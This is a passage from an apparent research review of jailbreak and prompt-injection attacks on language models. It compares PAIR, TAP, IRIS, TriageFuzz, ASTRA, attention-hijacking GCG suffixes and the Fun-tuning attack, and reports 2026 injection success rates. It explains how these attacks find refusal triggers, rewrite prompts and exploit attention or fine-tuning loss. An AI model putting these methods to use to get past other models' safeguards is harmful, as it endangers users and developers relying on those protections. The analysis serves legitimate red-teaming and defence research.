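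None of the tests removes the refusal score used to choose between candidate prompts. Some of the lead over the baselines probably comes from that score, which contains no information about individual tokens.

Attention weights are also a doubtful measure of influence. A high weight means that a head copies a lot of information from a token, but later layers may ignore it. The token may also be passing on information from other tokens. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the smallest changes to a model's internal values that would restore a refusal. These changes mostly involved the tokens of the request in early layers, then shifted towards punctuation and the formatting tokens after the request in middle layers. A head in the middle of the network could therefore give its highest scores to tokens that carry the refusal signal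 but didn't cause it. Chen and colleagues could have checked for this by deleting tokens and comparing the effects with the scores, but they report no such check.

The judge is also a source of uncertainty because it classifies whether a reply breaks safety rules, not whether it fulfils the original request. An attack that rewrites the most harmful phrase may make the request milder, and a reply to the milder version could still count as a success. The researchers argue that their comparisons hold because every attack faced the same judge, but this requires the judge to make the same errors on each attack. It may not, since PAIR, TAP and TriageFuzz may alter requests to different degrees.

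### Does token influence transfer between models?

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, who studied ordinary classification tasks instead of refusals. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In the main test, each model read a passage and answered a true-or-false question about it. The researchers recorded the log-odds of the answer,

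ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false),

and measured the influence of a sentence or word by how much its deletion changed ℓ.

For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median r² across pairs was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the influence of sentences and 0.17 (a correlation of about 0.41) for the influence of words. Random variation between runs can't explain the low agreement on sentences, because repeating the measurements on the same model gave nearly identical results.

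Even the 0.72 overstates how closely the models agree. It fell to 0.50 for questions whose answer was "true" and 0.41 for those whose answer was "false" when the researchers analyzed the two groups separately. Much of the agreement came from models telling the groups apart, the same problem as with the 0.90 correlation between refusal scores. Separating the groups barely changed the agreement on sentence influence.

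Attention gave the opposite pattern. Average attention weights were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but they explained less than 1% of the variation in another model's deletion effects. Ignoring whether a deletion raised or lowered the score, they explained about 20%. A surrogate's attention scores can therefore look reliable, because every open model produces similar ones, while revealing little about what drives the target. (TriageFuzz uses one carefully chosen head instead of an average, so its scores may be better than this.)

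These results suggest that a surrogate is more useful for finding an important passage than an important word. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where one part of the text most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. On the rest, it did so 47% of the time. Refusals of plainly harmful requests probably resemble the first group, since a single phrase often makes the request harmful. TriageFuzz also works with phrases, which should make it less sensitive to errors about single words.

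But a simple method that chose sentences by word overlap, without using a model, got 63% of the easier cases right. The surrogate beat it by 19 points, much less than it beat guessing. Comparing a surrogate with random positions, as the TriageFuzz study did, doesn't show how much of its advantage word overlap alone could achieve.

A surrogate's explanations also tend to be more accurate when it resembles the target model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) measured how well LIME explanations computed on one model predict another model's behaviour on computer science exam questions. LIME fits a simple formula to the effects of removing parts of the input. Explanations computed on Qwen 32B predicted that model's behaviour with 89% accuracy, compared with 81% for explanations from Qwen 7B, 72% from Llama 8B, and 61% from the much smaller Qwen 0.5B.

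The evidence is mixed on whether the same words trigger refusals in different models. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) used attribution to find the tokens behind false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. Words related to theft and insults ranked high in several model families. Other triggers were common only within one family, and the Llama models had a more varied set. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a possible reason for these differences. It traces false refusals to ordinary wording that surrounded the harmful phrases in a model's safety training, and that wording would differ between developers.

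Finished attacks are harder to transfer between models than trigger locations. When Jin and colleagues altered film reviews with TextFooler to fool a smaller network, BERT still classified 90% of them correctly. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that jailbreak text that drew the source model's measured focus away from the harmful words often failed to do so in the target. Transfer is more reliable between similar models. Across 380 pairings of 20 open models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found no pair with very similar internal representations and poor transfer. TriageFuzz avoids much of this problem because it uses the surrogate only to locate the trigger and tests each new prompt on the target.

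### Why the target's self-knowledge adds little

If a surrogate can locate the phrase that triggers a refusal, an attacker doesn't need the target model to explain the refusal, and a developer gains little protection by preventing such explanations. The TriageFuzz results are consistent with this, since the attack worked on the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without prompting either one to explain its refusals. However, the rewriting model received their replies, so any reasons for refusing in those replies could have helped it.

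Self-knowledge could still help find the triggers a surrogate misses, which are mainly those peculiar to one model. But those triggers seem to matter most in false refusals. Removing an incidental trigger from a plainly harmful request leaves its harmful meaning in place, so the model will probably still refuse. The triggers a surrogate is most likely to miss may therefore be the least useful for a jailbreak.

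Information about possible replacements could be more valuable than information about the words already in a prompt. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses a direction in a model's internal values to score words across the vocabulary by their effect on refusal, including words added to an otherwise unchanged request. Such a list could help against a closed model only if the scores transfer to it, and the low agreement on single words in classification tasks is a reason to doubt that they would.

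A direct test of self-knowledge would run TriageFuzz three times with the same rewriting model and query budget. The first run would use phrases chosen by the surrogate, the second would use phrases identified in the target's own answer, and the third would use phrases chosen by the rewriting model unaided. Similar success rates in all three would mean that neither the surrogate nor the target gave the attacker any information that wasn't already obvious from the request.

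## Attackers that only read the model's replies

An attacker can learn from a refusal without analyzing tokens. The refusal may identify the objectionable part of the request, and if it doesn't, the attacker can ask. Some attacks use such replies to revise their prompts, and at least one involves asking the model why it refused. Other attacks work about as well with almost no feedback, which limits how much an accurate explanation could help.

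### Revising a prompt after a refusal

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which one language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and tries again. PAIR runs 30 conversations of up to three attempts each, so it uses at most 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 88% of JailbreakBench's 100 requests against Vicuna-13B and 48% against GPT-4, with averages of 10 and 24 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% against Vicuna with about 256,000 queries. Against the best-defended models of the time, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests for Llama-2 and none for Claude 2.

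Much of PAIR's success doesn't seem to depend on the replies. The attacker writes the first prompt in each conversation before seeing any reply, and successes came most often on the first or second attempt, partly because the requests that remain by the third are the hard ones. Removing the instruction to assess each attempt before writing the next lowered the success rate against Vicuna only from 93% to 87%. Removing the example prompts instead, which show the attacker what kinds of prompt tend to work, lowered it to 76%.

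*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, which writes four variants of each prompt, discards any that no longer match the original request, and sends the rest. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the screening, it succeeded on 72% with an average of 55.4 queries. The screening cut queries by more than half, even though the model doing it had no information about the target and checked only whether each prompt still matched the original request.

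### Asking the model why it refused

*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) presents IRIS, an attack that uses a single model as both attacker and target. Each round takes three queries: one to try the prompt, one to ask the model why it failed and one to ask for a new version. IRIS treats any reply of 20 words or more as an answer and runs for at most four rounds. A final query then asks the model to revise the reply instead of the prompt, for a maximum of 13 queries.

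The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, according to human judges, and the average number of queries. Ramesh and colleagues took the figures for TAP and PAIR from the TAP study.

| Attack | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 98%, 6.7 queries | 92%, 5.3 queries |
| TAP | 74%, 28.8 queries | 76%, 22.5 queries |
| PAIR | 60%, 39.6 queries | 44%, 47.1 queries |

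IRIS used about a quarter as many queries as TAP and succeeded more often. Its count includes the queries for explaining and rewriting, while the other two counts leave out calls to the attacker's own models.

But the attacks also differ in ways other than the explanation. TAP and PAIR used Vicuna-13B to write their prompts, while IRIS used GPT-4, a far more capable model. TAP and PAIR also had no step comparable to IRIS's final query.

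That final query accounts for a lot. With two independent tries per request, the full attack succeeded on 100% of requests for GPT-4 and 98% for GPT-4 Turbo. Without the final query, the rates were 68% and 54%. Ramesh and colleagues also ran the final query alone, on text that had nothing to do with the request, and it succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 74% on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo, then, one query with no explanation and no rewriting beat two full tries of explaining and rewriting. (An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo gave way to it only 8% of the time, so this weakness was peculiar to certain models.)

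The 98% can't be attributed to the target's self-knowledge, because neither test includes rewriting without the target's explanation or with another model's explanation in its place.

Ramesh and colleagues include the explanation step because they found that a well-trained model tends to refuse when asked outright to improve a rejected prompt, and that asking for an explanation first prevents this. This reason doesn't depend on the explanation being accurate, so a false one might also prevent the refusal. IRIS worked much better on stronger models, with its success rate rising from 18% on Llama-3-8B to 94% on Llama-3.1-70B. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models' greater ability to follow the attack's instructions, which is a general skill.

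### Self-knowledge or skill at rewriting

In the IRIS study, prompts worked better on the model that had refined them than on the other model tested. On GPT-4, its own prompts succeeded on 98% of requests, compared with 76% for GPT-4 Turbo's. On GPT-4 Turbo, its own prompts succeeded on 92%, compared with 78% for GPT-4's. These gaps may not reflect self-knowledge, because IRIS kept each prompt for getting past the model that wrote it. Prompts selected on one model will usually do better on that model, whoever wrote them.

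Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, ran a better test. This attack asks a model to reword a harmful question, sends the result to the target, and repeats this up to 25 times. The rewriting model gets no explanation, and it doesn't see the target's replies either. Takemoto used two models in both roles, always testing the prompts on the actual target. The table gives success rates on 390 questions:

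| Target | Target rewrites for itself | Other model rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini-Pro | 83.3% | 67.1% |

When either model was the target, its own rewrites did about 16 points better than the other model's. A difference in general skill can't explain this, because the more skilled model would have done better on both targets.

The model could still have this advantage without knowing why it refuses. A model that rewords a question uses phrasing that is common in its own output, and the training that shaped this phrasing may also have taught the model to treat it as harmless. Its rewordings would then work well on itself even if it couldn't explain why. Many of the questions also didn't need an attack. Without one, GPT-3.5 answered 34% of them at least once in 25 tries, and Gemini-Pro answered 56%.

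Takemoto compared PAIR, which uses the target model's replies to revise its prompts, with rewording that uses no feedback. With the target model also serving as PAIR's attacker, PAIR succeeded on 72.8% of questions for GPT-3.5, 84.6% for GPT-4 and 84.1% for Gemini-Pro. Rewording without feedback succeeded on 81.0%, 85.4% and 83.3%. PAIR should have done clearly better if the replies contained much useful information about what to change.

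Attackers could also use a model's self-knowledge by asking it in advance whether a prompt will work. *Modeling LLMs via Structured Self-Modeling (SSM)*, a post by the security vendor Zenity Labs, suggests this approach but does not measure whether it reduces the effort an attack takes.

### Jailbreaks that produce little

All these success rates depend on what counts as success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack with a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4. Most of the replies they got weren't refusals, but were too vague or incoherent to be useful to an attacker.

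They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, that scores each reply to the original request as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but rates only 0.2 for both detail and plausibility scores 0.2. A judge that looks only for refusals would count it as a complete success.

Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests. On GPT-4o, only two jailbreaks had an average score above 0.5. The most effective methods, including PAIR, used one language model to write prompts for another. Picking the best of the 37 for each request gave an average score of 0.95, so the model was far from safe.

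The researchers compared other judges' scores with the median rating from five people for each of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching replies for stock refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, and PAIR's original judge overstated it by 0.15. The phrase search also ranked the jailbreaks badly, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. HarmBench's classifier, which many later studies use, was nearly unbiased and had a correlation of 0.82.

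A jailbroken model can answer and still give the attacker little, partly because jailbreaks make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

An attacker's effort is best measured in queries per useful answer. If an attack needs 10 queries per reported success and a third of those successes are useful, it needs 30 queries per useful answer. Inflated success rates can also distort comparisons between attacks. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 was 90% with GPT-4 as the judge but 74% with human judges, and this 16-point gap is larger than many of the differences between rival methods. Inflation is a particular risk for attacks such as TriageFuzz, which rewrite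 the words that trigger a refusal, because the rewriting may make the request milder.

### Four kinds of explanation

An experiment could separate self-knowledge from the other possible benefits of an explanation. It would start from the same refused prompts every time and give the same attacker one of four things:

| Condition | What the attacker receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target's explanation | The refusal and the target's own reason for it | T |
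| Another model's explanation | The refusal and a second model's guess at the reason | O |
| False explanation | The refusal and a plausible but wrong reason | F |
| No explanation | The refusal alone | N |

The total benefit of the target's explanation then splits into three parts:

T − N = (T − O) + (O − F) + (F − N).

T − O is the gain from hearing the refusing model's own explanation rather than an outside guess. O − F is the gain from a good outside guess over a wrong reason. F − N is the effect of having any explanation at all, and it could be negative if false reasons mislead the attacker. If T, O, F and N were 60%, 58%, 50% and 40%, the model's explanation would add 20 percentage points over no explanation, but only 2 of them would come from its self-knowledge.

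Asking the target for a reason takes a query, so an attacker that gets no explanation should be able to use that query toward another attempt. In IRIS, dropping the explanations would allow six rounds instead of four within the same 12 queries. The explanations should also be similar in length and tone, and the judge should score replies against the original request without knowing which condition they came from.

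The false reasons also need checking. Researchers could delete the phrase given as the cause in each explanation and see whether the target still refuses. The same check would show how often the target's own explanations are right, but it would miss correct ones when a second phrase is enough to cause the refusal.

The choice of requests could decide the result. If a request is plainly harmful, the same phrase will trigger both models' refusals, and T will equal O. The experiment therefore needs some requests that one model refuses and the other answers. The budget should also be small enough that the attacker fails about half the time, because a success rate of 98% leaves little room for improvement.

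IRIS's 50 requests would be too few to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points between conditions. With success rates near 50%, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 10 points. Detecting a true difference of 10 points four times out of five takes about 400 requests per condition, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,600. Using the same requests in every condition would somewhat reduce the number of requests needed.

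The experiment is worth running twice, once with a separate attacker that never refuses to help and once with the target as its own attacker, as in IRIS. Since the separate attacker always cooperates, explanations can help it only through the information they contain. If explanations help only when the target attacks itself, they probably work mainly by making the target more willing to cooperate.

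T − O will most likely be small. When Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations of ordinary answers with explanations from another model, about 90% of the benefit remained. The result could be different for refusals, because safety training varies between developers and an outside model may not be able to predict how a particular target behaves.

### Stronger models as attackers

The experiment has to keep the attacker fixed because the choice of attacker makes a large difference. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four attacks, including PAIR and TAP. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language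 models.

For a given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. Write a and t for the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, and logit(p) for log(p / (1 − p)). The typical fitted relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79.

If the attacker and the target both score 50% on the exam, the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. Raising the attacker's score to 73% increases the success rate to 72%, while raising the target's score instead reduces it to 7.5%. Against an average target, a better attacker could therefore gain far more than the 16 points that Takemoto's models gained by rewriting for themselves. The formula doesn't fit every model. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than it predicts from their exam scores.

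Panfilov and colleagues also varied the judge that gives PAIR's attacker feedback. More capable judges rated the replies more accurately, but the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries stayed nearly constant. Better judges only helped pick out the best prompt afterwards. This is further evidence that the quality of feedback matters little. However, a score contains less information than an explanation, and the two attackers tested were small models that may not have been able to use better advice.

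Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, can run an attack with little help. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them written instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests. They counted a reply as a success only if it received the highest harm rating, which required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The headline success rate was 97%, or 68 of the 70 requests.

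That figure counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced such a reply. If every pairing worked independently 10% of the time, at least one of the 36 would work 98% of the time, so the results for each model are more informative. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests. Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its plan to the target or slipping into the role of defender. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of reply to at least one attacker on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave that kind of reply to more than about 4% of them.

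The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Attackers and targets have both improved since, so the absolute rates are out of date. The gap between attacker and target is more likely to still matter.

### People compared with automated search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with several methods and got success rates above 90% on most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They report results for both a gradient attack and a trained prompt-writing model on only one defence, where the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the prompt-writing model succeeded 98% of the time.

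In the automated search, a language model proposes new prompts after seeing earlier ones, the target's replies and a second model's ratings. The researchers chose replies as feedback because a record of success or failure alone doesn't show whether the search is making progress, and because they didn't find the target's probabilities useful either. They consider replies more useful than the PAIR results suggest, but they report no test with the replies removed.

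This search and the entrants in an online competition attempted the same 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The competition had more than 500 participants and offered cash prizes. At least one entrant succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries.

This doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search ran once on each. If each person had a 5% chance, at least one of 100 people working independently would succeed 99% of the time. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. Participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would help the search considerably.

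Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in general ability. The competition is only weak evidence against that forecast, because it tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaks and pooled many people's attempts.

How many queries an attacker could still save depends on the target. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without an added defence, the search succeeded in every case, with a median of 13 queries, so even perfect knowledge of the decisive tokens could save only about a dozen queries in the median case. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75% of cases, and the successful attacks took a median of 58 queries. An accurate explanation could help most with the failed attacks, and with the 68 requests on which none of Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers got a top-rated reply from Claude 4 Sonnet. Neither study tested whether asking the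 target for its reasons would have changed the outcome.

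## Prompt injection guided by attention

An attacker who has a model's weights, and not just its replies, can measure which internal components affect those replies. Pandya and colleagues built a prompt-injection attack, ASTRA, on such measurements. They had found that gradients gave GCG little help against SecAlign, so they used a different loss for most of ASTRA's search. ASTRA succeeded more often than GCG in every comparison on SecAlign but took about twice as long to run.

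### Two instructions, one supply of attention

A language model produces each token by combining information from the tokens before it. Each attention head controls part of this mixture by giving every earlier token a weight, and the head's weights add up to 1. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on one passage, only 0.3 is left for the rest of the prompt. So the more weight a head gives to an injected instruction, the less it can give to the user's.

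Like SecAlign, the earlier defence StruQ trains the model to ignore instructions in the accompanying data. Both use special markers to separate the data from the user's instruction, and both filter fake markers out of the data. StruQ trains the model on examples of correct behaviour, while SecAlign trains it to prefer a reply that answers the user over one that obeys the injection. Handwritten injections had almost never worked against either defence. GCG had succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ and almost never against SecAlign.

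If the injected instruction were the only text in the prompt, the model would follow it. ASTRA approximates this condition by searching for text that draws the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from everything else.

### Measuring heads instead of words

A typical model has more than a thousand attention heads, and most of them barely affect any particular output. Pandya and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each head affects the word the attacker wants. Write a(h, k) for the weight that head h gives to token k just before the reply, and y for the wanted word. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the head's sensitivity is

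S(h) = average over prompts of Σₖ |∂ log p(y) / ∂a(h, k)|.

The prompts came from a public collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers set the lowest three quarters of the sensitivities to zero and used the rest as weights in a new loss:

L = Σₕ S(h) × (1 − the share of head h's attention on the injected instruction).

Suppose two heads each give the injected instruction 10% of their attention, and their sensitivities are 5 and 1. Text that raises the first head's share to 30% lowers the loss by 1.0, while the same rise in the second lowers it by 0.2.

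ASTRA minimises this loss for 350 steps, using GCG's method of shortlisting and testing tokens. It then runs 150 steps with GCG's usual loss, which depends directly on the probability of the wanted word.

Unlike a ranking of influential words, S(h) describes a part of the model, and it is measured on prompts unrelated to the one under attack. It doesn't show which words in the user's document affect the answer. As with GCG, the attacker doesn't need to know that. The measurement gives the attacker a better way to compare replacements.

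The measurement is also fairly crude. Because the formula sums absolute values, it can't distinguish heads where more attention to the injection helps the attack from heads where it hurts, so the loss pushes them all in the same direction.

### Results against SecAlign

As in their comparison of gradient-chosen and random candidates, the researchers injected an instruction to print one harmless word. The attack succeeded if the reply began with that word. ASTRA and GCG started from the same text and had the same number of steps and candidates. The table gives success rates in per cent over 40 cases:

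| Adjustable tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 35 | 45 | 72.5 | 70 | 82.5 |

As the token budget grows from 20 to 35, ASTRA's lead over GCG widens from 7.5 to 27.5 points on Llama but shrinks from 42.5 to 12.5 points on Mistral. ASTRA was already close to its ceiling on Mistral with 20 tokens, so GCG could narrow the gap as the budget grew.

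A longer budget helped GCG a lot. Fifteen extra tokens raised its success rate by 32.5 points on Llama, more than ASTRA's lead at any budget. Tokens may be the cheaper resource for a real attacker, since an email or web page has room for far more than 35 of them. Pandya and colleagues argue that developers should test a defence at several budgets and judge it by how slowly the success rate rises. (The first 20 tokens went after the injected instruction and the extra ones before it, so some of the improvement may come from their position.)

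Forty cases is a small sample. ASTRA's 25-point lead on Llama with 25 tokens means 23 successes against 13. The margin of error on that lead is about 21 points either way if the two sets of results are treated as independent. ASTRA's lead in all eight comparisons is reassuring, but the comparisons reuse the same cases. The researchers had planned to use 50 cases and dropped ten because their hardware couldn't handle them. The dropped cases were probably long, since the memory needed for attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length.

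### The lead at equal running time

Both attacks ran for the same number of steps, but each ASTRA step took roughly twice as long on the researchers' hardware. An attacker could therefore run GCG twice, from different starting texts, in the time ASTRA takes to run once. If the two runs succeeded independently, GCG's success rate with 25 tokens would rise from 32.5% to 54% on Llama and from 57.5% to 82% on Mistral. ASTRA's rates were 57.5% on Llama and 77.5% on Mistral.

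Those figures for GCG are upper limits, because GCG will often fail again on a case where it has failed once. Still, much of ASTRA's lead could disappear if both methods had equal running time. The clearest exception is Mistral with 20 tokens, where two GCG runs would reach at most 54%, compared with ASTRA's 75%. Attention is more clearly useful there, or on cases where repeated GCG runs fail.

The tests on StruQ leave a similar doubt. With 20 tokens, GCG alone broke 28 of 40 cases on the Mistral version and 23 of 40 on the Llama version. ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining 12 Mistral cases and 8 of the remaining 17 Llama cases. A second GCG run might also have broken some of those, but the researchers didn't try one.

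Pandya and colleagues tested whether the sensitivities contribute by running ASTRA with other weights: all heads equal, only the first layer, only the last layer, and the sensitivities without the cut-off. Their chosen weights consistently led to a lower loss. Equal weights use the same attention loss without the information about which heads matter, so this is good evidence that the information helps the search. But they compared only loss curves, not success rates, so the comparison doesn't show how many more attacks the sensitivities made possible.

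### Jailbreak suffixes that capture attention

In earlier work on jailbreaks, *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the adversarial suffix in the model's last layer. This raised the average success rate across seven open models from 64.3% to 70.6%. Unlike ASTRA, the attack draws attention to the suffix itself and does not identify the most influential heads.

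GCG suffixes capture attention even without such a term. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. The researchers optimised 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

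To test whether this attention causes the jailbreaks, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the flow to the formatting tokens just before the reply made nearly every jailbreak fail, while blocking it to other parts rarely did.

The suffix does more than get the model to open with agreement. When the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the model and repeated the test, cutting the same path still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

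The patching test instead tried to make failed attacks succeed. The researchers took 300 pairs of prompts, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, the two tests show that this path is necessary in nearly all cases and sufficient in most, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and success.

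Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of the attention output at the last formatting token came from the suffix. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful request's contribution fell to almost nothing. Suffixes that contributed more tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The trend also held among attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

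An attacker could use this measure to screen suffixes, since it takes one pass through the model and no generated text. The screen would be rough, because a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. Rewarding attention during the search took no extra computation and raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

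The same finding suggests a defence. The researchers took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. On a set of attack prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points. But the suffixes in these prompts came from attacks on the unmodified models, and an attacker who knew about the defence could optimise against it.

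### What an outsider can use

An attacker needs the model's weights to use ASTRA. In their tests, Pandya and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the whole prompt, including the user's instruction, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. Someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the next visitor will ask an agent to do.

The goal was also unusually simple. ASTRA measures sensitivity for a fixed output, but an attacker who wants an agent to leak a private conversation can't specify the exact output in advance, because it depends on what the conversation contains. The researchers leave outputs that vary to future work.

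An attacker could optimise text on an open model and send it to a closed one, but the ASTRA paper doesn't test whether its text transfers. The earlier attention-based jailbreak gives attackers little reason for optimism. When Wang and colleagues sent suffixes from open models to closed ones, attention guidance raised the average success rate only from 42.7% to 45.5%.

Attackers can still get useful information about a closed model through services such as fine-tuning. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used Google's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a closed model on their own examples. The service reported a loss during training, which reflects how improbable a given answer is under the model. The researchers used this loss to compare versions of an injected prompt without seeing the model's weights, gradients or attention.

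They tested the attack on 40 injection examples, each with a handwritten instruction surrounded by 40 adjustable tokens. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. These are the success rates:

| Injected text | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction alone | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| With tokens chosen by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
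| With tokens chosen by reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The loss clearly helped, but it accounts for only a little over half of the improvement on each model. The random version also did well because both versions tried the text from each of 45 rounds on the target and kept the best. Without the random version as a control, the whole gain of 38 to 40 points would have seemed to come from the leaked information.

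In this study, each round used one call to the fine-tuning service to choose a position and another to choose a replacement, or 90 calls per example in total. An attacker who already knew the best positions could have skipped half of these calls. That knowledge may not be needed, though, since random positions still gave good success rates in a simulation on an open Gemma model. The calls were free but slow, taking about 15 hours per example on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

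Choosing text by its loss no longer helped much when the researchers moved the text from Gemini 1.0 Pro to the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Text chosen by loss succeeded 86.5% of the time and text chosen by random numbers 82.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. Google restricted the service's settings in April 2025 to block the attack.

### Prompt injection rates in 2026

The models in these experiments are old, and developers now report much lower attack success rates for some agents. Anthropic publishes such figures in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. VentureBeat quotes them for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February), Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5 (June), and TechFeed for Claude Opus 5 (July).

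| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | 28 mixed scenarios | 1 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | 28 mixed scenarios | 15 | 2.0% |

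The rates come from different tests, so comparing them within a test is safer than treating them as a single trend. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, scored 2.09% on the coding test used for Fable 5, and 0.5% and 5.5% on the mixed one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 likewise reports that resistance to prompt injection was among the model's largest safety gains as an agent, across coding, computer use and web browsing. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes.

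*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's score for how well GPT-6 Sol resists instructions hidden in outside material. If that score is the share of attacks the model resisted, just under 3% succeeded. The score for direct attacks was 99.99%.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the single-attempt rates suggest. If every attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would pass 99% after 24 attempts. It was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. (The rates after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the sample may be small.)

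These rates also affect how much an attacker could gain from better information. At 17.8% per attempt, an attacker needs about six attempts on average to succeed, so better information could remove only a few. At 0.2%, the average is about 500, and doubling the success rate would cut it to 250. The mixed test used 1,130 attacks chosen to work broadly, so its 0.2% doesn't measure how Opus 5 would fare against text optimised with knowledge of its own attention heads, which only Anthropic or someone else with the weights could test.

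## What explanations reveal about classifiers and monitors

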